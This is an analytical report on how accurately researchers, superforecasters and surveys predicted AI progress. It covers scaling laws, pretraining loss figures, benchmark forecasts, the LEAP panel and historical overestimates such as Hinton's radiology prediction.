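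A model could memorise answers instead of learning how to work them out. For addition, this works at first, since there are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers below 100. But there are a trillion pairs below a million, and GPT-3 had 175 billion weights to store everything it learned. At some point a procedure for adding takes up less room than a list of answers and predicts new sums better. GPT-3 had only partly learned such a procedure. In OpenAI's tests, it got all the two-digit additions right but fewer than one in ten of the five-digit ones.

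The argument shows that a nearly perfect predictor would need to reason but, as nostalgebraist later objected, not that building one would be practical. Branwen admitted that the argument had never convinced him before GPT-3, because it felt like a magic trick. Training might need more text than exists or impossibly large networks, or the model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to think.

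That last doubt also affects the comparison with people. A model could match people's average error by remembering names and dates far better than any person while still reasoning worse than people do, so matching that average isn't enough to show that it understands what people understand.

### What the scaling law predicted

The scaling law for GPT-3 gives the loss as

loss = 2.57 × *C*<sup>−0.048</sup>

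where *C* is the computing power used in training, in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a computer does in a day at a million billion operations per second. GPT-3 used about 3,640. Raising 3,640 to the power −0.048 gives 0.675, and multiplying by 2.57 gives a loss of 1.73. The same calculation works for larger models:

| Computing power | Predicted loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
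|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.73 | 18% |
| 10 times more | 1.55 | 21% |
| 100 times more | 1.39 | 25% |
| 1,000 times more | 1.24 | 29% |

The loss here is per token, so it isn't directly comparable with the errors per character above. Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by about 10%, and halving it would take nearly two million times as much computing power. The formula can't hold forever, because it sets no lower limit on the loss and some of what people write is truly unpredictable.

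Branwen wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second is in nats. GPT-2 had a perplexity of about 10, equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. That is a loss of 3.32 in bits (the base-2 logarithm of 10) or 2.30 in nats (the natural logarithm). The loss therefore fell by about a quarter, and even that is approximate because the two models' losses were measured on different collections of text.

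The correction makes the change in abilities more striking. A fall of about a quarter accompanied the change from a model that wrote nice paragraphs to one that could learn tasks from its prompt. According to the formula, another thousandfold increase in computing power would bring a slightly larger fall, of 28%. The formula can't be used to predict which abilities would come with that fall, because it has no term for arithmetic, translation or anything else a model might do. Branwen asked himself in 2020 what the further fall would bring, answered "I don't know", and added that he knew of nobody who did.

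### Few people were impressed at first

OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper without a blog post or publicity campaign. Branwen (2022) recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that people scoffed at the waste of training a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 for moderate benchmark gains. He sums up the consensus with the title of a post by nostalgebraist, "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper".

The benchmarks gave people some reason to be disappointed. Branwen himself thought the standard scores gave readers no reason to expect such funny and inventive writing. Many people became interested only when OpenAI let some of them use the model that summer. Half a year after its release, the paper had won a best-paper award and, as Branwen tells it, researchers were hurrying to say they had predicted the result all along. By 2022 they were calling it boring, because anyone could get better results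 by making a model larger.

This account was written by a believer in scaling about his opponents, and it names few of them. nostalgebraist was a blogger, so that post is little evidence of what leading researchers thought. The award shows that some prominent people in the field recognised the paper's importance within months. Still, if people were unimpressed by GPT-3 at first and later claimed to have foreseen its importance, that would explain why it is now so hard to find anyone who admits to having dismissed it.

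### Why didn't Google build it first?

Google had far more money than OpenAI, and its researchers had invented the Transformer, the network design that every GPT model uses, in 2017. But Branwen concluded that Google's two AI laboratories lacked the vision. He thought Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on speculative work. DeepMind, which Google owned, believed that general intelligence would require the right algorithms, which researchers would have to invent one at a time, using the brain as a guide. DeepMind was happy to make each algorithm bigger once it worked. OpenAI was betting that a single simple network would learn most of the necessary abilities by itself.

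Cost doesn't explain DeepMind's choice very well. GPT-3 took only about twice as much computing power as OpenAI estimated AlphaGo Zero had used, the Go-playing system DeepMind announced in 2017. DeepMind would evidently pay for an experiment of roughly this size on a problem it cared about, as it had with Go.

Products matter more in explaining Google Brain's large models. A month after GPT-3, Google described GShard, a translation model with 600 billion weights that used only some of them for each token. Google's researchers were clearly willing to build at that size, but Branwen thought they did so mostly because they expected to use such models in Google Translate.

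Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said at Stanford in December 2025 that Google had not taken the Transformer seriously enough or invested enough in computing power, and had been afraid to release chatbots because they say dumb things. The lack of seriousness and investment supports Branwen, but the fear was about damaging a famous company's reputation, which was less of a worry for OpenAI. Brin had given up his executive job in 2019, so he isn't an ideal source on what people at the laboratories were thinking in 2020.

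Branwen's harsher claim, that OpenAI's competitors were too "hidebound" to catch up until it was too late, now looks wrong. In October 2020 he added that no model had come near GPT-3. That November and December, DeepMind trained Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, but didn't announce it until a year later. An outsider couldn't have known, which is a good reason not to infer what a laboratory believes from what it has published so far.

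OpenAI also had less to lose. As Branwen points out, it could never have beaten DeepMind by using DeepMind's approach with less money. For a laboratory in that position, a bet that will probably fail can still be the best choice, so OpenAI's bet on scale is weak evidence of what its leaders expected.

### How much credit do the believers deserve?

The results surprised Branwen too. He had expected GPT-3 to have closer to 100 billion weights, and had thought other large models showed that the benefits of size were beginning to fade. He asked whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that the results would appear where they did, and answered, "Not that I know of."

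Elsewhere in the same essay he calls the decade's progress "easily predicted" for anyone who "listened to the right people". But a student in 2010 had no easy way to tell who the right people were. Picking out Moravec and Legg today is again selecting with hindsight, this time in favour of the believers.

If 20 small laboratories each stake everything on a different idea with a 5% chance of working, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. Its founders will look like visionaries, and hardly anyone will remember the other 19. The Cyc project, which began in 1984, was also a bet on size. Its founder thought a machine would acquire common sense once people had entered enough facts by hand, but the project didn't produce anything like GPT-3.

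Luck doesn't explain everything OpenAI did, though. Before GPT-3 came out, Kaplan and colleagues published curves that gave a numerical forecast. It could easily have failed, but GPT-3's loss continued the trend. The people who bet on scale had checked their idea more carefully than most of those who laughed at it, whatever their bet implies about research taste.

The researchers who expected scale to work still got an important part of it wrong. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra computing power on larger networks. In 2022 DeepMind, the laboratory that supposedly lacked vision, corrected this advice when it found that developers should increase the size of the network and the amount of text in about equal proportion. Its Chinchilla model, with 70 billion weights, outperformed Gopher, which was four times as large and had used the same amount of computing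 power.

Branwen's later record is mixed as well. In 2020 he thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race. In 2022 he expected the large companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let ordinary people use their models directly, and to hide them inside search engines instead. ChatGPT came out that November, and the companies rushed to compete with it. In a later note, Branwen calls this his most important wrong prediction. He also admits that he was once very interested in software that automatically searches for better network designs, and that this work turned out to be a waste compared with making a standard model larger.

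His better forecasts from 2022 included rapid progress in generated video and, more tentatively, a leap in automated theorem proving. He was right about the direction of the field far more often than its sceptics were, but someone who followed him closely would still have been unprepared for ChatGPT.

### The loss since GPT-3.5

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that these figures are the key to understanding progress in AI. He thinks most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor.

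OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Give the model "I really like", look up the probability it gave to the actual next word, "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. The average over all the tokens is the loss in nats. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures:

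| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted a trend to this data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times faster. A scaling law would not predict this acceleration. If developers multiply their computing power by the same factor every year, the loss falls by the same percentage every year, so each drop is slightly smaller than the last. With GPT-3's exponent, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 40 times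 more computing power. That estimate is rough, because the exponent comes from web text and OpenAI's figures come from code.

The break doesn't refute scaling laws, which assume that the training method stays the same. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a fairly ordinary explanation, that the sudden fall in loss is mostly delayed progress, followed by a rush to use computing power that had accumulated in the meantime. By this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then around March 2026 released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the loss should soon return to a gentler slope.

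Some of the change might also come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, which can shift the loss per token even if a model predicts equally well.

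The same data counts against the view that nearly all progress would come from pretraining. Mowshowitz observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Yet OpenAI made its big jump on ARC during those years. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, which had about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a general measure of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

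Open-weight models show a similar pattern. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that when pretraining loss is held fixed, reasoning models still gain capability about half as fast as the best open-weight models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Branwen deserves some credit here, because in 2020 he imagined a large pretrained model as the core of a system that also learned from thousands of tasks through reinforcement learning. But the scaling hypothesis in its simplest form doesn't account for the progress of 2023 to 2025.

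A faster fall in loss doesn't guarantee faster progress in abilities either. General capability indices haven't shown the same break in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens before they answer, so a base model that predicts better might gain less from long reasoning than an older one did.

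Jared Kaplan, whose 2020 paper gave the field its scaling laws and who is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, though it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. Such forecasts cover only general strength. When OpenAI's chart appeared, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's expectation for a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 doesn't yet change this, because "transformative" is too vague to check. A checkable prediction would have to name an ability that models lack today and the loss at which it will appear.

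## When experts gave numerical forecasts of AI progress, how far off were they?

Between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts predicted how well AI systems would do on several named tests. The predictions were part of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute organised to study long-term threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI.

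Only some of the tournament's experts worked on AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 59 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biological threats answered the tournament's question about AI and human extinction, along with 15 people who study existential risks in general. At most a few dozen of them were therefore AI specialists, so the tournament is better evidence about well-informed people than about leading AI researchers.

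Three of the AI questions concerned benchmarks. MATH consists of competition problems for secondary-school students, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests whether a model has understood a long passage. Participants predicted the best score that any model would reach by June 2025. They also predicted when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability that each group gave to what happened:

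| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold standard by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected too little in all four cases, and the superforecasters, who had the better record on general questions, were further off.

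### How bad is a miss like this?

To score a forecast, write 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtract the probability that the forecaster gave, and square the difference. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. For the Olympiad question:

- the experts score (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84
- the superforecasters score (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95
- someone who knew nothing and said 50% scores (1 − 0.5)², or 0.25.

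The person who knew nothing and said 50% gets a much better score than either group. But if no AI system had reached the gold standard, the experts would have scored 0.007, the superforecasters 0.0005 and that person 0.25 again. Over many questions to which the experts gave 8.6%, they would beat someone who always says 50% unless more than about 29% of the events happened, the rate halfway between the two forecasts. We can't tell from a single gold medal whether events of this kind happen 9% or 40% of the time, so it can't show that the experts were badly calibrated.

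The four surprises look more damning together. If the results were independent, multiplying the experts' probabilities would give an implied chance of about 1 in 500 that all four would happen. For the superforecasters, it would be about 1 in 32,000.

But these results, like the 2025 benchmark scores, tend to rise together. In the extreme case, an Olympiad gold would never occur without the three high benchmark scores. The chance of all four would then equal the chance of the gold alone, which the experts put at 8.6%, or about one in 12. Events with a one-in-12 chance happen often enough that one of them wouldn't show a forecaster was biased. The superforecasters gave the gold 2.3%, or about one in 43, so they did worse even on this generous assumption. The tournament is therefore fair evidence that the superforecasters' probabilities were too low, and weaker evidence that the experts' were.

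The participants overestimated progress in two other technologies, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. The median superforecaster predicted that making a kilogram of hydrogen with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 by 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

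The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across the 38 questions that the institute could score, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The experts' smaller errors on AI may therefore be partly due to a general tendency to expect progress in their own field, which happened to be right in this case.

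Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules across those 38 questions, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The result shows how much a forecaster's reputation can depend on the mix of questions. It doesn't mean that the participants' AI forecasts were worthless, because predicting no change would have done very badly on MATH.

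The tournament's participants could have learned from an earlier contest, in which forecasters underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid skilled forecasters to predict scores on those tests and two tests of computer vision, and published their forecasts in August 2021. The best model at the time got 6.9% on MATH. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but Google's Minerva had scored 50.3% by then. On MMLU they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. They overestimated progress on one of the vision tests, which measures how well a model handles images altered to fool it, forecasting 70.4% when the result was 66.6%.

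Steinhardt's reaction is more relevant to the question about leading researchers than the contest is, because the contestants were mostly not machine-learning specialists. They predicted 52% on MATH by 2025, and Steinhardt wrote that this sort of progress seemed wild to him. A model nearly reached that score within a year.

### Surveys of conference authors

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed a much larger and more representative sample of machine-learning researchers. Its surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023 went to people who had published at leading conferences, and 2,778 of them answered the 2023 survey. It ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still listed those results as "coming soon".

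The best-known question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A second question asks the same thing about occupations. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast gives each a 50% chance:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, researchers' forecast for when machines could do every task moved 13 years earlier. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, because no machine can do every task. But a group that brings its estimate forward by 13 years in 14 months has presumably concluded that it used to expect too little progress. The change in the sample doesn't explain the shift, because although AI Impacts invited authors from six venues in 2023 instead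 of two, those from the original two gave very similar answers to the rest.

From 2016 to 2022, a period that included GPT-3's release, the forecast date in AI Impacts' data for AI to be able to do every task moved by one year, and the date for every occupation moved 28 years later. These changes don't fit neatly with *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods for predicting advanced AI, which describes the history of such surveys as a consistent shift towards earlier dates.

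The surveys also cover narrower tasks, 18 of which appear in all three. Compared with 2016, respondents to the later surveys gave earlier dates for only three of these tasks and later dates for 15. Some of the delays must reflect disappointment, since a task that AI still can't do by the forecast date needs a new date. Others may reflect inattention, since AI Impacts kept every old task on the list, even those it thought AI could already do, and nobody can answer "how many years until this is feasible?" with a date in the past.

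The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. The 2023 respondents expected machines to be able to do every occupation 69 years later than every task, though machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too. AI Impacts also asked each question in two forms, giving half the respondents years and asking for probabilities, and giving the other half probabilities and asking for years. For the "every task" question, people given years put the 50% point 34 years away and people given probabilities put it 17 years away, a larger difference than the change in forecasts that followed ChatGPT.

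Getting a single date from these answers requires fitting a curve to each person's three estimates and then combining the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement calls. A headline such as "researchers expect human-level AI in 2047" therefore depends on many unstated choices. The change from one survey to the next is more trustworthy than the date, because AI Impacts made those choices the same way each time.

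Forecasts for narrower tasks are a better test, because some of their dates can now be compared with events. The 2016 respondents expected AI to be able to write a good high-school essay by 2026, but ChatGPT was writing passable ones by the end of 2022. In 2023, respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. Given what coding agents could do by early 2026, this was probably about two years too late, a small error for this kind of question.

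The experts were much further off about mathematics. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems worthy of top journals within 22 years, and of solving long-standing open problems, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, within 27 years. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in November 2026, about three years after the forecast.

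If the chance were the same each year, a 50% chance over the 27 years to 2050 would imply a 7% chance within the first three. So the respondents thought it very unlikely, but not impossible, that AI would do it so soon. They also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems. When AI Impacts asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last for machines to take over, they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics.

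In the 2016 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues found that neither citations nor seniority predicted people's dates for human-level AI. Where respondents had studied made more difference. In 2023, those with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected machines to be able to do every task 11 years sooner than other respondents did. If eminence made little difference in later years too, the surveys roughly reflect what leading researchers thought. But we can't learn much from them about the very top of the field, because only about one in six of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, and any sample of this kind contains few Turing Award winners.

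### One year ahead

Forecasts for a date only a year away have done considerably better. The 2025 benchmark forecasts that Epoch AI examined, which came from a survey by AI Digest, were mostly close, with Cybench the main exception. The size of a miss is easier to judge beside how far the scores moved. This table starts from the best results available once OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024:

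| Benchmark | Starting score | Gain forecast | Actual gain | Forecast as a share of actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 27 points | 47 points | 57% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 35.5 points | 48.1 points | 74% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 94% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 16 points | 16.7 points | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 16.3 points | 9.2 points | 177% |

A forecast of no change would have missed the four percentage scores by about 30 points on average, three times as much as the median forecast did. The forecasters clearly knew something about where AI was going.

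Epoch AI read the explanations that some respondents gave. On Cybench, many said only that the test looked hard and hadn't extended the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because the scores would attract scrutiny. That second mistake was about what companies would announce, not what models could do.

Respondents had reasonable arguments for their overestimate on SWE-bench Verified. They pointed out that companies were working hard on the test, reasoning models suited it, and benchmark scores usually rise quickly once they start to climb. All of this was true, and Epoch AI found it slightly puzzling that the score stopped near 81%.

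Out-of-date starting points also caused errors. The survey at first gave 55% as the best SWE-bench score, and some respondents were still reasoning from that figure after o3 had reached 71.7%. It also gave $4.7 billion as the starting figure for the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, so even with the right starting point they would have forecast at most about $19 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion.

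Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three levels rose. On weapons, Epoch AI thinks respondents underestimated how much a model could help someone with only basic training. Most of the biosecurity experts in a Forecasting Research Institute study also hadn't expected AI to cross one critical threshold before 2030, but the institute (2025) announced that it had done so in early 2025.

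Half of the AI Digest respondents expected machines that could do every task by 2030, while AI Impacts' respondents thought such machines quite unlikely by then. People who already expect fast progress have less room to underestimate it. But within the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected such machines by 2030 predicted the next year's scores no more accurately than those who expected them later.

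### What the expert panel expected in 2025

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Murphy and colleagues set up in 2025, includes more prominent people than any of the other groups. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, 277 of its experts, 63 of them computer scientists, estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

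AI did it about 14 months later. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium problem. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, the same month that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis solved a full Millennium problem.

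Under the same scoring rule as before, the 10% forecast scores 0.81 and the 20% forecast 0.64. They shouldn't count as two separate failures, since a proof in 2026 necessarily counts against both. Many of the more sceptical panellists also had a technical reason for giving low numbers. The Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, which they argued made 2027 and even 2030 almost impossible. Someone who thought the question depended on the prize could have expected the proof and still said 5%.

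Most of the sceptics' reasons were about mathematics, though. They thought the problems needed deep conceptual breakthroughs, and some thought those would require an entirely new kind of AI system. One pointed out that gifted teenagers can solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon using known techniques, while a mathematician can spend a career on a Millennium problem. Several mentioned that models were solving less than 10% of FrontierMath's hardest set of problems. These points were reasonable at the time, but the panellists were wrong to judge how long the problems would stay difficult by how difficult they were then.

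The panellists with high forecasts often relied on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. People later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, about the flow of fluids. OpenAI's October proof was on a different subject. Panellists who relied on the remark therefore deserve somewhat less credit than their scores suggest, even if they were right about the date.

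The median doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. A quarter of them gave at least an even chance of this happening by 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less. Murphy and colleagues calculate that, across the questions that let experts express uncertainty, disagreement between experts accounts for 51% of the total variation and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%.

People outside the panel did no better on this question. Superforecasters and the public gave answers similar to the experts'. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 for a version of the question titled *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024). This version was stricter because it required the AI system to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

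The panel's forecast of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 also looks too low. It covered the three easier tiers, on which 23% of the experts expected at least 90%. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of the hardest tier, so it is very unlikely that AI systems are still below 75% on the easier ones. The public's median forecast was even lower, at 50%, so expertise did help people to expect more.

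The panel's coding forecasts went out of date even faster. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the score forecast for 2030, soon after the survey closed.

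A reader's comment on the institute's post suggests that the jump from 7% to 33% was smaller than it looks. The hard set contained only 15 problems, so a single lucky solution would add nearly seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 had solved five problems. The best four models before it had each solved one, but not all the same one, so its total was only two more than their combined three.

Later results make luck an unlikely explanation for the whole gain. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* lists ratings on the scale used for human competitors, which runs from about 800 for a novice to 3,800 for the best competitors. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is rated 2,176, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 2,887 by May 2026. A gap of 711 points means the stronger competitor should win about 98% of the time. These ratings also cover easy and medium problems, so they don't convert into a score on the hard set.

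LEAP's experts had seen all this by the spring of 2026, and their forecasts were still slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May, that asked about METR's 80% time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI system completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The gain over the earlier record was already 84% of the gain the median expert expected for the year.

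### Direction, size and whether the bias has shrunk

LEAP's results look worse than they are because underestimates can be confirmed sooner than overestimates. A forecast that AI will score 33% in 2030 can be proved too low in 2026, as soon as a model passes 33%, but it can't be proved too high until 2030 is over. The only errors anyone can find in the panel's long-range forecasts today are therefore underestimates, even if the panel has been too optimistic on half its questions. LEAP's median expert also expects self-driving cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030 and AI to assist with 18% of working hours. Either number could prove too high, but we won't know for years.

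The 2022 tournament's benchmark questions, Steinhardt's contest and the AI Digest survey don't have this problem, because forecasters predicted scores by a fixed date that has passed. The forecasts were too low on all three of the tournament's benchmarks, both of Steinhardt's language tests and four of the AI Digest's five benchmarks, although two of those four were almost correct. They were too high on SWE-bench Verified and on Steinhardt's test with altered images. It is fair to say that experts expected too little progress in language, mathematics and computer use, but that description doesn't fit their forecasts about technology in general, or even about every part of AI.

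The size of the error depends mostly on how far ahead people were looking and how quickly the field was moving. A small mistake about the rate of progress grows with time. If people expect a quantity to double every year and it actually quadruples, they will be wrong by a factor of two after one year and a factor of 16 after four. This is why one group can predict next year's FrontierMath score to within a point while another, with equally good information, is years off on when AI will solve a famous problem. The 2023 survey's date for a Millennium problem was off by 24 years, which sounds more extreme than it was, because the respondents were wrong about the speed of AI progress and had no good way to turn a speed into a date.

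Forecasters show some signs of learning. In 2021, Steinhardt's forecasters were 38 points too low on MATH after less than a year, while the largest one-year miss in the AI Digest survey was 20 points. On the Millennium problems, conference authors surveyed in 2023 gave AI a 50% chance of success by 2050, and LEAP's answers two years later imply a date in the late 2030s. LEAP's question was only about substantial help from AI, which is an easier standard, but the change was in the right direction. The superforecasters have changed the most. In 2022 they expected less of AI than the experts did on every benchmark, but by May 2026 they expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

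But the most accurate forecasts came from people who already expected very fast progress, so their accuracy doesn't show that the field as a whole has corrected itself. LEAP, which repeatedly surveys the same panel, comes closest to testing that. Its experts have been raising their estimates, but so far AI has improved faster. They underestimated AI's coding performance in December 2025 and had the result by January, yet in the spring they made an end-of-year forecast that a single model nearly reached within three weeks.

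## When have AI researchers expected too much?

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would write music that critics admired. No computer beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997, thirty years after his deadline.

Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, with a range of 13 to 30. By 1970 he had moved his date for a machine far cleverer than any person to about 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, who helped found the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

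Some of the most famous quotations from this period are less reliable evidence. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years of doing any work a man can do. But in the same passage he expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage over them, such as work on rough ground and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI. I'm still inclined to count the forecast as wrong, because machines didn't gain the technical ability Simon predicted in that time, but he wasn't predicting the end of human work.

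Minsky may never have made his best-known forecast. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal, and later said the quotation was made up. Errors elsewhere in Darrach's article give us reason to believe him. Darrach calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and describes a Stanford robot as ready to explore the Moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky recalled agreeing instead with a colleague's estimate of four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of him endorsing that estimate before 1981. We should count Minsky's 1967 prediction as a failed forecast, but not the *Life* quotation.

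The best evidence from the period is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. It asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human:

- 27% said within 20 years
- 32% said in 20 to 50 years
- 42% said in more than 50 years.

Nearly six in ten respondents expected human-level AI within fifty years, a period that ended in 2022, so they expected it too soon. The survey's respondents were not selected with hindsight, and they overestimated AI progress, whereas this report asks whether researchers underestimated large language models.

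### Radiologists and driverless cars

Geoffrey Hinton, who later decided he had underestimated language models, made the field's best-known recent overestimate. At a 2016 conference in Toronto, he said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. According to the fuller quotation in the magazine Inside Story, he thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten.

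Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States instead grew by about 10% over the decade. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, and in May 2026 employers had 7,469 open positions. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

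Joshua Gans, an economist who was present when Hinton spoke in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction, that AI would take over the task of diagnosis, was within Hinton's expertise. The advice also depended on the demand for scans, the rest of a radiologist's job, and how hospitals get paid, which were outside his expertise. In 2025 Hinton said he had been speaking only about image analysis.

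The advice was bad. Besides reading scans, radiologists consult with other doctors and perform procedures, so they can spend the time AI saves on that work. AI has also made scans faster and cheaper, which has helped increase the number doctors order. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes in the US, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading.

This payment rule also means that employment figures can't settle whether the prediction was right, because hospitals would still need radiologists even if software read every kind of scan better than they did. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) reports that AI systems can now find abnormalities, measure tumours and move urgent scans to the front of the queue, and that some can suggest a diagnosis. These abilities cover much of what Hinton had in mind, but they don't amount to reading scans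 better than a radiologist. His five-year date was too early, and his ten-year date looks too early as well.

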